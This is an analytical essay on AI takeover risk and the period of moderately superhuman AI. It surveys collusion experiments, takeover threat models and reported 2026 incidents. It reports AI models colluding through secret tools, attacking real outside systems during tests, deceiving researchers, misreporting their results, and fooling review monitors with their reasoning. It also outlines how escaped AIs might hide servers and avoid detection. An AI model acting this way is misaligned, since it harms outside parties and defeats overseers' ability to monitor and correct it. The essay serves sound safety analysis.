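Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would collude when they were free to refuse. In a game with four agents, they offered one agent a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. They told the agent plainly that the tool was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

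Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, a private channel and hints, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused until the researchers removed the mention of unfairness from the offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%.

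The researchers then had four small models play with the tools. In the first game, Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and can challenge each other's claims. With a private channel, the colluding players' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In the second game, players gather apples and have to clean a river to keep them growing. Once the alliance formed, the players outside it almost stopped cleaning.

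These are games, and the first one rewards deceit. Some of the willingness to collude came from the instructions. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 100% of the time when told to maximize its survival and points, but only 14% of the time without that instruction. The eight models with openly available weights behaved the same either way.

The agents colluded against other AIs, which matters for the question of takeover. Nothing in the experiment suggests that AIs side with each other just because they are AIs. They formed alliances when it benefited them, and such alliances could as easily include people. One honest agent could also prevent a lot of collusion. GPT-4.1 picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, and Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3% of the alliances GPT-4.1 sought were formed.

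An AI conspiring against humanity would risk being reported by the other AIs it tried to recruit. Suppose it needs 50 others to join it, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to people. If they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If all 50 are copies of one model and make the same decision, the chance is 95%. A variety of models might therefore protect people better than many copies of one model, as long as their developers haven't trained the same flaws into them.

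### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that if AIs cooperated against people, they could win through numbers without being any more intelligent than we are. He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

The reason is that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running one copy. Whoever trained the AI could reuse the same computing to run it for

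10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, which might quickly bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky's figures are for an AI that arrives in about 2036, and they require far more computing power than the hardware of recent years could provide. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ operations per second in 2023. At that rate, the training run would take more than 30 years. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 30 times the world's 2023 capacity, or five doublings. The number of copies also depends on how much computation training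 takes. If the first human-level AI took only 10²⁷ operations to train and each copy still needed the same computing power to run, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, and five million at 100 times would do the work of 500 million. Karnofsky's figure is within that range. But if running each worker takes as much computing as in Karnofsky's calculation, even 10 million workers would need all the computing in the 2023 estimate, so Amodei must be counting on much more efficient copies, much more hardware or both.

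An advantage in speed also differs somewhat from an advantage in numbers. At 100 times human speed, an AI could do a week of continuous planning in under two hours, which would be a huge advantage in a cyberattack. It would still have to wait for a factory to be built or a laboratory culture to grow, and Amodei notes that the physical world may limit it.

The copies would also need somewhere to run. People could shut down the main data centers if they noticed an uprising, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to seek property with servers that people can't easily reach. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or make a company's servers look like they are doing normal work. Until the AIs had a real chance of winning, they would mostly behave well, much as unhappy populations avoid revolts they can't win.

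Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power would prevent a catastrophe if many companies and governments had AI. He replies that it wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from ours and were willing to coordinate, because we would then have to compare all the AIs with all the humans. That follows, but whether the AIs would be willing to coordinate is what's in dispute. Discontented populations often fail to revolt because nobody knows who else will join, and an AI looking for allies would also have to worry that a potential ally was a test set up by its developer.

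Having fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily be safer. Karnofsky points out that if people limited human-level AI to a tiny fraction of the world's computing power, a single escaped AI could run copies of itself on the rest, with little competition for that computing power.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Rivals can't restrain an AI that is too far ahead of them. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses history to estimate how far that is. He argues that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which would give it a 91% chance of winning. He also cites new types of warship that could each have sunk whole fleets of the previous type.

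Kokotajlo reasons that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Technology projects often have leads of that size. They might also be able to keep their secrets long enough, since a company leaks less than a national economy. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo gave a 30% or higher chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

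A later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, retracts an important part of this argument. Kokotajlo had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leading project has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If the rival's progress becomes ten times faster, it will discover those 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader will need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

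A project that made all its own discoveries could keep its lead in time, because its stock of secrets would grow as fast as everything else. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a 3-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

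This is also a problem for what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between developers can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. But the gap in ability might grow while the gap in months stays the same or shrinks, and it isn't clear which gap decides a war. When a commenter suggested that the lead in ideas does, Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and agreed there was probably a better model than his.

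He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if a project could keep it, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start probably could. He imagined AIs taking over the company that built them and then using it to take over a government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhanded methods, rather than war. The AIs would need to be well ahead of the government's own advisers and tools to do this, but not necessarily ahead of the rest of the world combined.

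The leads visible in 2026 are near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. In Epoch AI's hacking comparison, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 was roughly four to seven months behind Claude, and Anthropic and OpenAI were only a few points apart on the long physics projects. By Kokotajlo's conversion, a half-year lead would equal 5 years of industrial-era progress if AI made progress ten times faster, and 50 years if it made progress a hundred times faster. Only the 50-year lead would be enough. The real leads may be longer, because these comparisons leave out any stronger models that developers withhold, as Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from most users.

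### When misaligned variants spread

A balance among AIs could also shift against people gradually, without a war or a conspiracy. Developers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni asks which variants would dominate if each grew in proportion to the resources it kept.

Suppose aligned AIs keep 0.9 of their resources and leave 0.1 to people, while misaligned AIs leave people nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability 0.4 and take away half its resources, so its expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It keeps 0.8 on average, less than the 0.9 an aligned AI keeps, so misaligned variants gradually die out. In general, misaligned variants spread when the expected penalty is smaller than the share aligned variants leave to people.

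Now suppose that the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, and that misaligned monitors don't report anything. If a fraction *z* of the AIs is misaligned, the chance of detection falls to 0.4(1 − *z*). With 10% misaligned, a misaligned AI keeps 0.82 on average and still loses ground. With 60% misaligned, it keeps 0.92 and gains. The tipping point is where both kinds keep the same amount:

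*z* = 1 − 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Below one half, misaligned AIs die out, and above it they take over. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 50% misaligned |
| Chance of detection falls from 0.4 to 0.25 | 20% |
| Detected AIs lose everything | 75% |
| Aligned AIs leave people 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 25% |
| Aligned AIs leave people 0.02 | 90% |
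| Monitors come from outside the population | None: misaligned AIs always die out |

Aligned AIs become easier to displace as they give away more, because the gap widens between what they keep and what a misaligned AI could keep. Detection may also get harder as AIs become more capable and better at hiding what they can do.

Misaligned AIs might not start out rare enough to stay below a tipping point of 50%. If one popular model ran 60% of all AI agents and turned out to be misaligned, the population would start past that point. However, AIs don't yet grow by keeping resources for themselves. Developers and customers decide which models spread, and Mohseni counts their decisions to retire or abandon a model as penalties. A developer that retires every misaligned model it finds imposes the maximum penalty, so the main weakness is that it may fail to detect some of them.

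People also could not rely on one generous AI to make up for the rest. When several AIs care about people to different degrees, each would prefer that another provide for people's welfare. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The most caring AIs therefore give first and grow more slowly than the others, until most of the resources belong to AIs that care less. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch.

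## Can human institutions restrain an AI somewhat stronger than any person?

Human institutions monitor AIs from outside, and they have long experience of restraining people cleverer than the staff watching them. A bank can guard against fraudsters cleverer than any of its employees by requiring a second signature on large payments and having other people check its records. If money still goes missing, a court can order its return. An AI somewhat stronger than any person would have to get past safeguards like these, so comparing it with a single brilliant human understates the obstacles it would face.

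Such an AI would face people acting together, who have their own AI tools and control most of the world's money and infrastructure. They can cut off a data center's power, freeze a bank account or declare a contract void without outthinking the AI. It is less certain how many of them would act. The contest function compares the AI's resources with its opponent's, and that opponent could be a whole country or one company's security team, depending on who notices the problem and whom they can persuade.

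### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case that institutions can cope. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

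They distinguish between "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which the word "intelligence" conflates. An AI might be able to run a company better than any executive, but it has no power over the company until someone gives it the passwords and signing authority.

AI systems also tend to gain power later than they gain capability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They offer this as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain of it.

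*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the argument to AI that improves itself. Many limits on an AI's power come from outside it, so a better technical design wouldn't remove them. For example, an AI couldn't grant itself a license to practice medicine, however clever it became.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep most of this view but expect AI's abilities to continue improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they doubt it can yet. They see the same weakness in open-ended work that the physics projects exposed. In one of their evaluations, leading agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected.

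Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Defenders of the status quo tend to observe that clinical trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs faster, and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform to keep doing so. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want society to withstand misuse and accidents better, and they regard alignment as one defense among many.

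This is a good reply to the idea that an AI slightly smarter than everyone would soon run everything. It is a weaker reply to fears of an attack, because many of the bottlenecks, such as trials for new medicines, slow down only those who follow the rules and wouldn't delay the release of a new pathogen.

The argument also assumes that people will leave the limits in place. A licensing rule is outside the AI's control, but a legislature can repeal it, and voters may want that if AI doctors are cheaper and better than human ones.

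### Losing control without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control through a long series of decisions like that one. This could happen even if no AI sought power and each did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies and governments serve people at all. People control these institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit control, because the institutions need them to function. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly employ people to make things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs loyal security forces, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate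 this implicit control because we have never seen a society without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how citizens could lose their leverage over a government. Suppose the government collects 60 units of tax from people's work. Citizens demand reforms that would cost it 20, and if it refuses, strikes and unrest will wipe out half of those taxes. Refusing would cost 30, so the government gives in. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and taxes on human labor fall to 10 while taxes on AI companies rise. Refusing would cost only 5, so the government refuses. It starts to gain from refusing once taxes on people's work fall below 40. This can happen even if nobody in the government becomes crueler and the AI doesn't want anything.

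Kulveit and colleagues point to a real example in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, so explicit control can survive when a government has another source of income, at least if its institutions are already strong. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and advanced AI might end that dependence too.

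The argument is that competition would make people keep handing decisions to AI. Suppose that firms run by people hold 90% of a market and grow by 3% a year, while firms run by AI hold 10% and grow by 8%. The AI-run firms catch up after about 46 years. If the AI-run firms grow by 25% a year instead, they catch up in about 11. A society could probably notice the trend and change its laws several times in 46 years, so much of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about how large the advantage is and how quickly firms can exploit it.

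Changing the laws might not be enough, because each institution can weaken the others. Companies that profit from AI can lobby the government that regulates them. If the government responds to unemployment by taxing AI and supporting everyone, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economy no longer has to serve people as long as the state does. People's welfare then depends entirely on the state.

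In the milder version of the outcome, people are rich but have little influence over the future. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for resources until they can't afford necessities. Cohen and Hutter's AI has to defeat humanity before it can take the energy, but here people gladly sell it to AI through legal transactions.

The argument therefore depends less on an AI's strength than the others do. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* points out that people could hand decisions to an AI because it makes them better, faster or more cheaply. An AI that made slightly worse decisions than a human manager at a thousandth of the cost might get the job. But people would lose their leverage only if the handover were very broad. If a moderately superhuman AI had serious weaknesses, people would still do a lot of necessary work, and the agents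 that Kapoor and colleagues tested still had such weaknesses.

### Would people let it happen?

For decades, people have owned software that is far better than they are at some decisions, and it doesn't seem to have disempowered them. AI Impacts gives this as the main counterargument. A driver who follows a navigation app's directions still chooses where to go. Keeping control probably depends mainly on whether people can go back to making the decisions themselves. The driver can switch the app off and read the road signs, but a company that dismissed its accountants ten years ago would find it much harder to do without its accounting AI.

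The same page quotes the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trustworthy adult to ask and can't tell an honest candidate from one who merely interviews well. This comparison seems too pessimistic for an AI only somewhat stronger than people. Shareholders who couldn't run a company themselves still hire executives, and auditors, competitors and courts keep those executives fairly honest.

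Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that moves towards disaster without resisting. All of their feedback loops make the problem worse, but history has many examples of feedback that slows such changes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance this time because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better at organizing.

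But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and fewer people feel it. Jedlička also expects some people to defend the technology. Employees of AI companies and businesses that rely on them would have good reason to do so, and "organized humanity" might use much of its strength fighting itself.

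Jedlička still sees a risk of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they *expect* very powerful AI, much as a rumor can ruin a sound bank. This could happen while AI is only moderately superhuman, or earlier.

Different countries will also adopt AI in different ways. Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections could soften the effects of job losses, while China's government could control how companies use AI. These differences make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in states whose people have the least influence. Whether these differences protect people depends on how much power a country loses by being careful.

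Owning the AI might not protect people indefinitely either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, but regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to get around a limit when it costs them more money. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of human power.

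Whether humans keep control of AI depends a lot on whether control helps or hurts the companies that exercise it. While AI makes serious mistakes, a company that checks its work may beat one that doesn't, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that more people will work on controlling AI. As AI becomes more reliable, companies will see those checks more as waste. Progress on alignment could therefore speed up the handover of control to AI, even though it makes each AI safer.

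### Real break-ins during tests

According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organizations' real systems, which it announced on July 30.

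That search missed some of the records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. It had happened in January, so about seven months passed before anyone at the company knew. A much wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside supplier. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic retracted that view and concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

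The models responded differently to signs that they were acting on real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed it. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying of the three, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In later experiments, it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

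The public library that hosted the harmful software removed it in less than an hour, while the developer took weeks or months to discover what its models had done. An outside institution's ordinary defenses can evidently work much faster than the AI's developer does. But 15 systems had already installed the software, and Mythos 5 used access from one of them to enter a security company's database.

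Anthropic also tested whether safeguards that it hadn't been using in these exercises would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking in public models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter that checks an agent's actions one by one | Would have denied 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
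| AI review of the records afterwards | Would have flagged about 1% of actions | About 50% | Would have flagged it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

New monitors that can halt a run reliably caught all of this behavior. The 1% figure is the most troubling because the reviewing AI had read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the reviewer only the model's actions, without the reasoning, the reviewer flagged about half of them.

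Layered checks protect much less when they share a weakness. If three monitors each miss a tenth of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all of them. If all three fall for the same arguments, one in ten does. A stronger AI would presumably be more persuasive, so some monitors should see only its actions.

People also couldn't have done the wider search by themselves. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan picked out. At ten minutes per record, that would have taken one person roughly 770 years of full-time work. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this an example of people controlling AI with better tools, but it also shows people handing over the job of oversight because AI does it far more cheaply.

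The history of Mythos 5 fits the second reading well. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. The company put a small commercial advantage ahead of a small safety concern. Kulveit and colleagues expect such choices to accumulate, though this one didn't hand power to an AI.

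Later models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior, but the drop suggests that developers can reduce a problem once they know about it.

Detecting the misbehavior was the hard part. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, since none combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The models did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign that they worked together or had goals beyond the exercise. A misaligned AI that hid its actions would be harder to find in millions of records. Anthropic warns that stronger models may recognize tests, behave better during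 them and undermine the monitors.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on August 4 a public body, the UK AI Security Institute, reported a separate case of unauthorized actions by Mythos 5, in the institute's own tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain the actions.

### A canceled release

OpenAI caught its next problem earlier. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,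 and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

OpenAI gave up a launch in a crowded market because of what its own testers found, which is evidence against the idea that competitive pressure always overrides caution. It lost little by doing so, though, since researchers were already publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. A company might find it harder to hold back a model if it had no replacement coming and a rival was about to take its customers.

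The tests worked because the model misbehaved while OpenAI was watching. A stronger model that could tell when it was being tested might have passed. Canceling a release protects the public, but it doesn't by itself prevent a developer from using the model internally, where an AI that helps build its successors could do a lot of damage.

### Security that doesn't depend on alignment

Institutions have to defend against both misaligned AI and people who attack them with obedient AI. Some defenses work against both. Anthropic believes that cutting its test exercises off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the break-ins that happened during them. If so, an ordinary precaution would have contained models whose misbehavior nobody had foreseen.

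That supports Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience. A hospital that installs software updates and limits who can log in is safer both from a criminal with an AI agent and from an AI acting on its own, even if no one has solved alignment. But a single configuration error defeated the precaution in Anthropic's tests, and most organizations have many more settings to get wrong. Attackers who can check every setting with little effort will find the errors.

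Ordinary security might also fail against an AI that could discover new kinds of attack. Good security practice would still block simpler methods, such as using a stolen password, so the AI would have to use its rare discoveries instead. Each use would give defenders a chance to notice and repair the flaw.

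## How long would the intermediate period last, and what can be done in it?

Governments and companies need time to secure software, pass laws and learn how AI misbehaves, but they may not get much. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at MIRI think moderately superhuman AI matters little, because overwhelmingly superior AI will soon follow. Even Cohen, who doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose an existential risk, makes an exception for AI that helps create more advanced AI.

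The length of the period depends partly on how its start and end are defined. Sensemaker's *After AGI* summarizes a Google DeepMind report that defines artificial general intelligence as roughly matching one human's general ability. The report uses "superintelligence" only for systems that outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in almost every domain. Moderately superhuman AI covers most of the range between the two and perhaps extends slightly past the superintelligence threshold, since a system that outperforms any group of experts might still lose a war with everyone else.

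### The case for a short period

According to MIRI's *The Problem*, AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch, learned without any human games, and surpassed every human player in three days.

MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Developers can redesign software quickly too, so an AI that is good at AI research could speed up its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and AI companies now call it recursive self-improvement.

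Critics object that the period measured in the Go example begins too late. Go programs could already play a reasonable game in 2009, about eight years before AlphaGo Zero. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from ordinary human strength to being clearly better than the best players.

Defenders of MIRI's argument reply that the important threshold is the point at which AI becomes good enough for a particular job. If a job tolerates mistakes in 10% of cases, software is useless while it gets 15% wrong, but can replace people almost at once when it gets 9% wrong, because it is also faster and cheaper. Jobs may disappear this way, but an AI that has just become good enough to replace a programmer could still be far from good enough to defeat a country.

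### What a few years would change

Critics of MIRI's argument think the situation would change a great deal if roughly human-level AI existed for three years before anything much stronger. Everyone would see that AI was a very big deal, including people who now dismiss the idea. Researchers could study misaligned AIs that were too weak to take over, and use other AIs to do safety research, improve security and watch for misbehavior. One critic thinks such a period would make a takeover about three times less likely. At least one of the critics is still worried, and puts the chance of a takeover at about 35%.

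Some defenders of MIRI answer that the extra years wouldn't change their advice not to build superintelligence. They see little point in discussing the speed of progress in a short public statement. But even if the advice is the same, an argument that leaves out three years of human-level AI ignores the period when people would have the best chance to respond.

### How AI speeds up AI research

AI abilities grow because developers use more computing for training and because they find better methods, which have the same effect as extra computing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite estimates that training computing has grown by about 4.5 times a year. Better training algorithms have been worth another factor of 3 a year, and improvements made after the main training run a further factor of 3. In total, it is as if computing had grown by

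4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40 times a year.

To double that pace, developers would need to make two years of progress in one, a factor of about 1,640. If training compute still grew by only 4.5 times that year, better methods would have to contribute a factor of about 365 instead of 9, which is as much as they used to contribute in 2.7 years.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally. Finding methods at 2.7 times the rate with the same experimental computing then takes about 2.7², or 7, times as much labor. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. If experiments mattered twice as much as labor, the same speedup would take 2.7³, or about 20,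 times as much labor, before allowing for harder ideas.

Tasks that AI does badly could hold progress back even more. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the researcher would get at most twice as much done. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work, unless researchers changed how they worked, for example by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

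### From doubled speed to superintelligence

Suppose that the distance from moderately superhuman AI to overwhelming superiority would take *N* years to cover at the old pace, and that AI has already doubled the pace. Each old-pace year's worth of progress then multiplies the speed by *k*. If *k* is above 1, progress compounds. If it is below 1, harder ideas and scarce computing gradually outweigh the help from AI. After *x* old-pace years of progress, the speed is 2*k*^*x*, so the whole distance takes

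(1 − *k*^−*N*) / (2 ln *k*) years,

or *N*/2 years if *k* is exactly 1. The table gives some results for invented values of *N* and *k*.

| Each old-pace year of progress multiplies the speed by | 2 old-pace years to cover | 6 old-pace years | 12 old-pace years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 months | 4.2 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 13 months | 15 months |
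| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months |

People who think that an AI must become enormously more capable before it can defeat humanity may be right, but if progress compounds strongly, this would extend the intermediate period by only a few months. It would add years if progress didn't compound. The calculation is crude, and no feedback loop can accelerate forever, but it shows that MIRI's conclusion depends mostly on *k*.

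### Evidence from inside the companies

METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying its speed of progress. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

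The figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Alternative choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. That interpretation no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included.

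Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, considers it the most important news about AI risk in years. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also says that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, close to the tenfold gain her model requires.

But a doubled pace doesn't show that progress is compounding. Every row of the table starts from a doubled pace, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which row is right. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders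 therefore can't check the evidence most relevant to how long the period will last.

Google DeepMind's statements are mixed. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the lab's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

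On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could be useful without reaching either threshold.

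Others use the term for something far more demanding. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said in August that AI was far from true recursive self-improvement, in which a model redesigns itself without help. 鲍 also reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that one researcher from DeepMind and one from OpenAI expected it in 2027 or 2028. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the main reason for the industry's enormous spending, so executives have some incentive to say it is coming.

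### Can AI do the research itself?

Epoch AI tested whether AI could discover a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips but no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

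GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it already knew. The figure is 35% on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

Newer models were probably trained on the paper, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after several bad results. The models had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea.

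Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the evaluation in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished human paper, whose authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges, with 12 hours to work on them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

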